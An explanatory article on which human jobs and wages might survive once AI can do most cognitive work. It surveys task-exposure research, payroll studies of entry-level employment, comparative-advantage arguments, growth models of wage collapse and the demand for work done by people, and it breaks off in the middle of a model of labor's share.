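# Which Human Jobs Will Remain Once AI Can Do Most Cognitive Work

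## How AI changes jobs while people still do part of the work

Labor economists, along with philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, study which jobs people would still hold, and on what terms, if machines could do most or all cognitive work. They give four main reasons why someone might still pay a person: human labor could save scarce computing power, buyers could want a person, machines could lack the physical skill, or a law or contract could require a human. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. Short of AGI, people still do part of the work in most occupations, and all the evidence so far comes from this stage.

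The debate often conflates three measures that can change in different ways: employment, real wages (what a worker's pay can buy), and the labor share (the fraction of total income that people receive for their work rather than for owning capital). Suppose output triples while employment stays the same and total real pay doubles. The average worker can then buy twice as much, but the labor share has fallen by a third. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), by the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson, puts the labor share in today's industrialized countries at roughly 60%.

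### Tasks, exposure and a moving boundary

A job is a set of tasks. A radiologist reads X-rays but also consults with patients, confers with other doctors and manages staff, so software that reads X-rays takes over only one part of the job. Economists therefore measure a job's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed job will not necessarily disappear. If AI halves the labor each contract requires and clients respond by ordering three times as many, law firms will need more lawyers.

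In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers could take over routine work such as filing, because a programmer can write down its rules. Work that relies on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, then seemed safe from automation. Medical diagnosis was one example. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne ranked occupations by their risk of computerization. They assumed machines could also do some non-routine tasks, but most of the workers they placed at high risk were still in transport, office support and production, and occupations with higher pay and more education still tended to be at lower risk.

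Machine learning systems learn from examples, so people no longer have to state the rules of a task before a computer can do it. Autor and Thompson describe this as computers beginning to acquire tacit knowledge themselves. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated occupational tasks by whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could speed them up. Many of the exposed jobs were now well-paid white-collar ones, including software development, which had looked safe from automation.

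The economist Daniel Susskind concludes that drawing such lines is a mistake. He assumes that machines will gradually take on more human tasks in an order nobody can predict, a process he calls "task encroachment". At the end of it, machines would do every economically useful task more productively than people, which is his own, more demanding definition of AGI. Even then, he sees three limits that might leave people with paid work. "General equilibrium limits" come from comparative advantage, because it can be efficient to leave people the tasks for which they give up the least other output. "Preference limits" come from buyers who care about the process behind a product as well as the result. "Moral limits" come from the belief that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant.

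Susskind does not think any of these limits is entirely reliable. The wage for the leftover tasks may be too low to live on, tastes may change, and moral objections that rest partly on results will weaken as machines' results improve. He and his father, Richard Susskind, had earlier made the related point that lawyers, doctors and accountants tend to confuse the personal contact through which they solve problems with the solution, which is what most clients want.

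### What researchers, economists and the public expect

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on these matters since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. In aggregate, they estimated a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they put the date at 2116.

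Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates for the two should be close together, but they are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The order of the questions may have mattered. Before giving a date for occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Wording did matter on the task question, where respondents who estimated the probability for a given year implied a date 34 years away, compared with 17 years for those who estimated the year for a given probability. It would be unwise to plan around either date.

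The ranking of occupations is a little more informative. Respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers and retail salespeople well before surgeons and AI researchers. Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds, however, the expected date moved earlier for AI researchers and later for the other three, which fits the shift in AI exposure toward office work. The questions also left out much of what might keep people employed. Respondents had to ignore any part of a job for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether automation would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopted it.

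In the first round of the survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers put the full automation of labor 122 years away. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey mentions another round from 2024, with results to follow.

In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. The experts were 1,013 US residents who had presented or published at AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, according to the CNET report *Americans See Lots of Reasons to Worry About AI, Pew Survey Finds*. Pew also asked about individual occupations. The figures for factory workers and software engineers come from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) for the public and NBC Miami for the experts.

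| Share expecting fewer jobs within 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

The experts are less worried than the public about jobs in general but more worried about truck drivers and lawyers. Their lower general concern may come partly from expecting new jobs elsewhere, since 19% of them thought AI would create more jobs overall, compared with 5% of the public. The public has since become more pessimistic. In June 2026, 71% of the 3,488 adults surveyed by Pew Research Center (2026) expected fewer jobs overall. The change was largest among people under 30. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of this group expecting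 fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

Economists expect a slower decline in work. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports forecasts that Karger and colleagues published in March 2026 for labor-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Participation was 62.6% in 2025. The economists' median forecast for 2050, assuming rapid AI progress, was 55%, with a range from 45.5% to 61%. The median forecast is a large fall, but more than half of adults would still have a job or be looking for one. The participation rate doesn't measure what the remaining jobs would pay.

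### Which part of the job the machine takes

Pay depends a good deal on which tasks machines take over first. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, make two assumptions. The first is that tasks can be ranked by the expertise they require, and a worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. The second is that tasks are bundled into occupations, so each worker must be able to do every task in their occupation that machines do not.

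If a machine takes over the simple tasks of a job, workers spend their time on the difficult ones. Each worker produces more, and the job becomes more specialized. Fewer people qualify for it, and those who do earn more. If the machine takes over the difficult tasks instead, people who couldn't do the job before can enter it. Employment rises, and competition from the newcomers pushes pay down.

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical occupations that, in 1980, both seemed likely to disappear. Software took over bookkeeping and accounting clerks' basic arithmetic and filing, leaving them to resolve discrepancies and other problems. Between 1980 and 2018, their number in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers and handheld scanners took over the skilled part of stock and inventory clerks' work,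 the tracking and pricing, and left them the counting and shelving. Their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period, while their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

These figures also show why the three questions need separate answers. The rough wage bill (the number of workers multiplied by hourly pay) fell about 5% for the bookkeeping clerks, although each remaining clerk earned 39% more. It more than doubled for the inventory clerks, even as each clerk became worse paid.

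Two examples prove little, and the growth of online retail, which needed warehouse workers with or without scanners, could also explain what happened to inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson therefore tested the idea on 303 occupations. They rated each task's expertise by how specialized the words in its official description were, and compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise went with an 18% rise in wages, while employment tended to move in the opposite direction from expertise. The wage pattern is easier to accept than the explanation for employment, since bookkeepers may have become scarcer simply because each could do more and employers needed no more bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson concede this possibility, but their model excludes it by assuming that when an occupation's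 output gets 1% cheaper, customers buy over 1% more of it.

The theory complicates Autor's earlier, more hopeful argument in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) that AI could let people with solid basic training make high-stakes decisions that elite professionals now keep to themselves. In health care, for example, nurse practitioners with good diagnostic software could do more of what doctors do, and earn more for it, if regulators and medical associations let them. Patients would get cheaper and closer care, though doctors' pay might fall as more people could diagnose patients. But wider entry also left inventory clerks badly paid. Whether it rebuilds the middle class depends on how much skill the work still requires once AI has done its part, and a tool good enough to lift a nurse to a doctor's level may soon make the nurse's judgment unnecessary.

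Autor and Thompson consider the case in which human expertise loses all its value. Beachfront land and social status would still be scarce, but labor would not, and most people would have nothing to sell. They expect trouble over how income is distributed and what would give people's lives purpose and structure. They also fear that democracy might not survive long once most citizens looked like claimants rather than contributors. As a hedge, they propose "universal basic capital", which would give every person a stake in productive assets from birth. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050.

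Autor and his MIT colleagues Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also argue that the outcome depends partly on the kind of AI that companies choose to build. In a February 2026 paper, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, they define pro-worker technologies as "technologies that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." Their case for such tools is that a system has to be right almost every time to replace an expert, but can make many more errors and still be useful as an adviser. A stethoscope, for example, helps a doctor without making the diagnosis.

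They doubt that markets will supply enough of it, because economic incentives and business habits favor applications that replace workers, and the US tax code treats spending on machinery more generously than spending on training. They want governments to change those incentives, for instance by using their large role in health care and education. However, the reliability argument weakens with each improvement in AI's accuracy, and it would no longer apply under AGI.

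### Early evidence on entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By contrast, Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year over a decade to growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital). *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), one of two large studies relevant to this dispute, cites both forecasts.

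The other, from Stanford, is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, with occupations sorted into five groups by exposure to AI. The paper finds no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group.

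Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ about 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15%. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay barely changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where people use it as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

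Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these patterns but do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it emerged before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. However, it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other studies that find weaker hiring of young people in AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

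The result does not fit well with Autor and Thompson's theory. They argue that AI takes over the expert part of a junior programmer's job, writing working code, so they predict lower entry-level wages and possibly more junior jobs. But in the payroll records, the number of young workers fell while base pay stayed roughly the same. Employers may be slow to cut starting salaries, or there may be less junior work to do, in which case the loss of tasks affects junior jobs more than the change in the expertise they require.

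Unlike the Stanford group, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard knew which workers used AI. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. In the late-2024 round, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay and hours through December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The average differences in earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This holds even for people who use chatbots every day.

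Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied chatbots and trained staff, 93% had used one on the job and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones such as checking AI output. Users were also somewhat more likely to change occupations. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other workers, but too few switched to noticeably change average earnings.

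Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI declined in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline. This is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the American gap in the Stanford findings, though it is not conclusive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparisons between adopting and non-adopting firms have their own problems, partly because a firm with no chatbots may still stop hiring juniors if it expects to need fewer of them. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap kept growing over those months.

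Unemployment so far is nowhere near what Amodei described, though his five-year forecast runs until 2030 and the group he singled out, entry-level office workers, is the one falling behind. The Danish result fits Acemoglu's forecast better than Amodei's but does not confirm it, because Acemoglu predicted productivity, while Humlum and Vestergaard measured pay and hours.

Even with perfect data, neither study could settle what happens under AGI. Both compare groups of workers within one economy, either more exposed workers with less exposed ones or adopters with non-adopters. A change that raised or lowered everyone's wages together would not show up in these comparisons, yet that is the main thing one would want to know about AGI. Both studies also observe people who still have tasks that AI cannot do as well or as cheaply, and the value of such workers can change abruptly. Autor and Thompson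 recall that in chess, for a short period, a human and a computer playing as a team beat either one alone, until the programs improved and the human partner no longer helped. Measurements taken during that period would have shown that the human's contribution was real, but not when it would end.

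## Whether people would still earn wages if AI could do every task

The best-known argument that people would still earn wages under AGI rests on the fact that even an AI that could do every task would have less time for other tasks whenever it worked on one. A chess program doesn't face this tradeoff because it only plays chess, so a human partner adds nothing once the program plays better.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

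The economics blogger Noah Smith gives a popular version of the argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He grants that AI may become better than people at everything. But AI needs computing power, which is limited at any given moment, and human brains don't. Using AI for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is what the same computing power could have produced in its next best use.

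Suppose AI produces $1,000 of value in an hour-long medical appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the same compute could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, Smith argues, it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine because the doctor gives up less by practicing it than the AI does. Smith adds that such a doctor might earn far more than today in a society made very rich by AI.

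Suppose that in an hour an AI can write ten legal briefs or teach two lessons, and a person can write one brief or teach one lesson. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five briefs for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one, so the person should teach.

If there are too few human teachers, AI teaches some of the lessons too. An hour of AI yields two lessons and an hour of human work yields one, so the person earns half of what it costs to rent the AI for an hour. The AI could also produce ten briefs in that hour, so the person's hourly wage always buys five briefs. Working alone, the person could have written only one, and comparative advantage guarantees this gain from trade.

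Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage the teacher can live on. If an hour of AI rents for $40, the teacher earns $20 an hour, or $160 for an eight-hour day. If AI becomes so plentiful that the rent falls to $0.40, the day's pay falls to $1.60. That still buys 40 briefs, because briefs have also become a hundred times cheaper. But food and housing require land, and if the land one person needs costs $10 a day, the teacher's pay won't cover it.

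Smith replies to people who expect very cheap compute that AI's opportunity cost never goes to zero, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. This is true but doesn't help the teacher. In the example, the AI gives up five briefs to teach a lesson at either rent. The outcome for the teacher depends on how much land the price of an hour of AI can buy, and that amount can fall even while total spending on AI rises.

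Smith acknowledges the danger that AI could take energy and land that people need. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and he favored laws to stop data centers from taking too much energy and land. He also thinks bottlenecks in chipmaking might keep compute scarce without such laws. For instance, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

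Dario Amodei expects comparative advantage to protect workers only temporarily. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he agrees that it will keep people relevant in the short term. He thinks it can do so even after AI is better at everything, provided AI stays expensive at some tasks or needs different resources than people do. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so capable and cheap that the argument no longer applies, though he gives no date for this.

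### The case that human labor becomes economically irrelevant

Many writers in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which have long debated advanced AI on forums such as LessWrong, expect the $1.60 outcome or something like it. They often compare workers to horses. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but keeping them took urban land and people's time that had more profitable uses. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people still keep some horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any given level.

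Maxwell Tabarrok replies in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that engines were close substitutes for horses, while AIs are not perfect substitutes for people. A commenter on the post answers that if AIs became perfect substitutes and were cheaper to sustain, the resources that keep a person alive would be better spent on running more AI. Under AGI, Tabarrok's reply holds only for tasks where buyers care who does them. A better objection to the analogy is that people, unlike horses, own land and vote. Smith expects governments to step in before AI makes food too expensive for people.

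In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why the rent of an AI-hour might fall so far. Two familiar economic principles conflict in the case of AGI, because it would be both labor and a manufactured product. One is that labor keeps its value as the population grows, because people find new productive things to do. The other is that the price of a manufactured product falls as demand grows, because producers learn to make it more cheaply. If an AI-hour earned $40 and cost a few cents to supply, companies would keep building chips and robots until the gap closed, and AIs could do the building.

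Replying to readers of *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes says any shortage of materials would be brief. He cites brains as evidence that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build a human-level computer, and says there is plenty of open land for solar panels. But covering land with solar panels is the kind of competition that would hurt the teacher in the example.

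The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that pace, a hundredfold drop like the one in the example takes less than two years. The American and Danish records show that wages have not followed, but people still do tasks that AI cannot, so their pay does not yet depend on the price of a machine that could replace them.

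Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance that wages fall too low to keep a person alive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He reasons that adding AIs is like adding workers, and each extra worker produces less unless buildings, machines and land increase too. Ordinary infrastructure might run short first, because things like the US railroad network grow more slowly than the world's compute, which doubles every few years. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, so Barnett thinks wages may hold steady or even rise for many years.

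He doesn't think invention can go on forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, land and energy limit a growing AI workforce, much as farmland limited growing populations before the Industrial Revolution. At that time, wages could not stay below subsistence, because workers died and labor became scarce again. With AGI, the floor on wages would be the cost of the energy an AI needs to do the same work, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person.

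The mechanism follows from its premises, but the probabilities are guesses, as Barnett acknowledges. The 20-year figure is the harder one to defend. Owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income, and the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but perhaps not for a long time.

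Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, mainly ask who would receive the income. Until now, production has needed both capital and labor. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, wages rose and the return on capital fell. This has kept capital owners' share of income in rich countries between about 20% and 40%. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so the owners' share would rise toward 100%.

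Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive.

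Wages need not fall just because labor's share of income does. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that this share falls toward zero in every standard model of sufficiently advanced automation, for the same reason that Italians earn less than everyone else in the world combined. Italians are not poor despite their small share of world income, and a tiny share of an enormous income could still be a good wage.

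Low wages do not have to mean poverty. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, published by the AI company Mechanize, expect wages to collapse but most people to become vastly better off, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. For the quarter of Americans who own nothing, that income would have to come from the government or charity.

### Why wages could collapse before AI does everything

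Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs for each. As technology advances, machines can do more complex tasks. In the model, people can do every task, and the economy needs all of them because more of one task is a poor replacement for another.

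Automation can raise wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding people into the fewer tasks that machines can't do. Investment in more machines then helps workers by making people scarcer relative to machines. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

In an economy with ten machines for every worker, where machines and workers are equally good at any task both can do, human labor stops being scarce once machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks. People then supply as much work per task in the remaining eleventh as machines supply in the rest. If machines become able to do more, some people have to move into tasks that machines also do, and competition holds everyone's wage down to the cost of renting a machine. In Korinek and Suh's version of this case,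 wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. The fall ends while machines still can't do 9% of tasks.

They simulate four scenarios, with two dates for AGI that come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Work that only people can do | Wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Shrinks by 1% a year but never runs out | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
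| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrinks very fast at first, then slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Everyone in the model still has a job after wages collapse. With the paper's parameter values, the wage is then a little over a third of its starting level, and under AGI it stays there while output grows by 18% a year. The labor share therefore falls toward zero. Wages recover in the fourth scenario because investment catches up and people can again concentrate on tasks that machines can't do.

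A permanent supply of tasks that only humans can do therefore doesn't guarantee good pay. With the same parameter values, wages grow fastest if machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if the rate stays above 18%, even though the tasks never run out. A government could protect wages by slowing automation, but in the baseline AGI scenario the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

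Fixed resources and faster research change the results in opposite directions. If a fixed resource such as land or minerals accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and human labor is no longer scarce after 25 years. If AI also speeds up research, wages can take off again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh do not combine the two effects in one model, so their work cannot show whether Barnett's forecast is right, which depends on which effect is stronger. The choice between the scenarios also depends on how complex the hardest human tasks are, which nobody has measured.

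### Wages as the price of saved compute

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks where the economy ends up if AI can do all valuable work with some finite amount of compute, and compute keeps growing without limit. His definition of AGI requires only that automating each task be possible, even if it is too expensive to be worthwhile.

He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, unless the value of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and national security. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

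Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. The number of people is fixed, so any bottleneck that depended on them alone would hold back everything else. Comparative advantage does not require leaving any bottleneck entirely to people. In trade theory, a country much larger than its partner often makes both goods, just as the AI in the example both writes briefs and teaches.

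In the example, an hour of human teaching saves half an AI-hour and an hour of writing briefs saves a tenth, so the person should teach and will earn the value of half an AI-hour. More generally, in Restrepo's model, people who compete with AI earn the value of the compute needed to replace them in the most compute-intensive task they can do. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than that, since otherwise automating their work would save money.

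If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes a simple sum:

output = A × (compute + human labor, measured in the compute it saves)

Before AGI, compute and labor multiply each other's effect, so more computers make each worker more valuable. After AGI, their contributions to output are only added together. Each extra unit of compute still raises output by an amount A, but wages level off at a cap. Supplementary work adds a separate term to the sum, but the cap applies to its pay too.

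By the same reasoning, labor's share of income can't exceed human brainpower's share of all computing power. Restrepo cites a range of estimates for a brain that tops out at 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives 10²⁸ for ten billion people. He cites 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run total for computers, which would leave labor at most one part in 10²⁶ of total income. That total is very speculative, but even 10³¹ would push labor's share below 0.1%. His figure for existing computers, however, is 10²¹, ten million times less than the human total, so the limit is of little use for predicting the next few years.

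### Whether total wages can fall

Restrepo also argues that AGI cannot reduce the total that workers earn. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked as people did before AGI, they would produce as much per person as in the old economy. The rest of the economy would lose what they now contribute, which equals their current wages in a competitive market. If they produced more in the zone than the rest of the economy lost, the move would raise total output. In an efficient economy, no such move can raise output, so current wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

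The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone's residents have their own land to farm and live on, they can ignore the price of an AI-hour. If they have to rent land, they must outbid data centers for it, and the teacher on $1.60 a day cannot. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages. He replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise, which would benefit landowners. Restrepo and Barnett therefore disagree more about whether land and energy will limit production than about AI.

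The comparison also depends on its starting point, which for Restrepo is an economy with no computers at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what people would earn if machines could do nothing. It therefore meets Restrepo's guarantee that pay will not fall below its level before automation, even though it is far below the wage at the start of their simulations. People whose pay has risen because of automation could still lose those gains.

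In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers, citing Autor and Thompson's finding that losing expert tasks lowers pay. They also question whether workers would still receive the full value of what they contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. Materials and energy might also limit growth, in which case Restrepo's results would hold only if AI could replace them too.

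Even if total wages rise, individual workers can lose pay. If a shortage of compute holds back automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If compute is plentiful and the limit is a lack of better algorithms, workers can lose a large part of their pay as soon as AI learns the last task that only they could do.

Thompson and colleagues think the whole process could take much longer than in Restrepo's model. Annual improvement in chip performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Epoch AI measured a much faster fall in cost, 13-fold a year, but this was for tests in math, science and games, and replacing a worker involves other costs.

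Their most basic objection is to Restrepo's claim that AI can do all valuable work. He considers whether a therapist or a nurse provides a human touch that no machine can copy, and answers that "quantity has a quality all its own." He argues that with enough compute, an AI therapist could be available at any hour, know the patient perfectly and never tire, and that few parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for their sick child because it lacked the human touch. In his model, the human touch only makes a job more expensive to automate.

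This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well. But Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators pay to see athletes' struggle and achievement. No amount of compute would let a faster machine replace a sprinter, so Restrepo's cap on wages would not apply to sprinters. Thompson and colleagues add that the economy could grow without limit even if AI never did such work, so Restrepo's conclusions about growth would still hold.

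## Work that is valued because a person does it

The human premium is the extra that buyers will pay because a person made or delivered something. It is easy to see in sprinting, where spectators pay to watch people run even though machines are faster. In most jobs, it is harder to tell how much of the price pays for the result and how much for the person. Philip Trammell uses the term "human-intrinsic goods" for the extreme case, in which a good is what the buyer wants only if a person provides it, such as a concert by human performers. Even these goods face competition, because machines can produce other things that customers come to like better.

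### Why buyers might insist on a human

Anton Korinek calls jobs "nostalgic" if they survive because people prefer to have a human do them. People have several reasons for this preference, and some look more likely to last than others.

Patients want care and a relationship from a nurse, as well as injections and clean dressings. In *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast from the Economic Innovation Group, the group's chief economist Adam Ozimek suggests that machines could lift elderly people out of chairs and watch for problems, leaving staff more time to talk with residents. This would keep staff employed only if residents want to talk to a person. Some people already treat chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and Restrepo's tireless AI therapist would be available at any hour.

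A tailor's customers may want status. A factory can match a bespoke suit's warmth and cut, but not its exclusivity. The desire to own what others can't is unlikely to fade as people get richer, but it won't necessarily keep tailors employed, because people can also satisfy it by buying something like a beachfront house.

Concertgoers want authenticity. In *Someday we will all be artists*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas describes discovering the band Geese and immediately looking up its members and its name, which changed how the songs sounded to him. An AI might have produced the same album, but there would have been no band to read about. Authenticity is hard for a machine to provide, but people mostly listen to recordings today, and one band can supply millions of listeners.

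People want a human judge because someone has to give reasons for the sentence and answer for it. Accountability also has a commercial role in medicine. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, expects AI to propose many new treatments that someone must explain to patients and accept legal liability for. Better machines don't remove the need for an accountable person, but they may let one person answer for thousands of decisions, so demand for accountability could survive while supporting very few jobs.

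### Imas's relational sector

Imas's essay *What will be scarce?* (2026) makes the most developed case that demand for work done by people could employ a large part of the workforce. He uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where the human provider is part of what customers buy. In his account, AI makes standardized goods cheap, so the same income buys more of them. As people become richer in this sense, they shift their spending toward goods with a high income elasticity, meaning that demand for them grows faster than income. If those goods are mostly relational, jobs shift to the relational sector too.

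Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. People eat at least as much as before but spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors like this one, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. He also notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was much higher for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

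The sectors he has in mind include education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services, which together employ nearly 50 million Americans. He thinks labor's share of income may shrink but still be substantial. He worries more about developing countries, whose economies depend on making standardized goods for rich ones.

Neither the 50 million figure nor the 75% measures what customers would do if offered an equally good machine. The 50 million figure counts whole sectors, so it includes everyone employers hire because no machine can yet do the work. The 75% helps explain why workers moved from farms to factories and then to services, but during that time services needed people whether or not customers cared about the human element.

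In EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (2026), Ozimek tries to fill this gap with examples of jobs that technology could have eliminated long ago. The player piano was invented in 1895, but hotels and bars still hire pianists, and the United States has more than 200,000 musicians and composers, the most since at least 1850. Chili's began putting ordering and payment tablets on tables in 2013, yet there are still 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect that number to fall by only 1% over a decade. There are also 67,500 travel agents. Imas adds the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

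These examples are weaker than they first appear. A reader of Ozimek's essay pointed out that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900 and the number of musicians only about two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. No machine has done the whole job of a waiter or cashier. Tablets take orders but don't carry plates, and self-checkout machines leave the scanning to the customer. Recorded sound could do the whole job of the orchestras that accompanied silent films, and those orchestras are gone. Ozimek accepts that lower cost or higher quality can outweigh the human touch.

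### How a mild preference could keep labor's share high

Trammell's essay for Forethought includes a model in which people end up spending nearly everything on each other's work, though they care about it only a little. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-intrinsic ones. A person's well-being is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 points of well-being and human work at most 1, so nobody needs human work to live well. An extra unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^−K, and an extra unit of human work is worth e^−L. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these values, which gives

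labor's share = Le^−L / (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

L can't grow much, because the number of workers can't exceed the population. In the table, L stays at 1 while machine-made goods become more plentiful.

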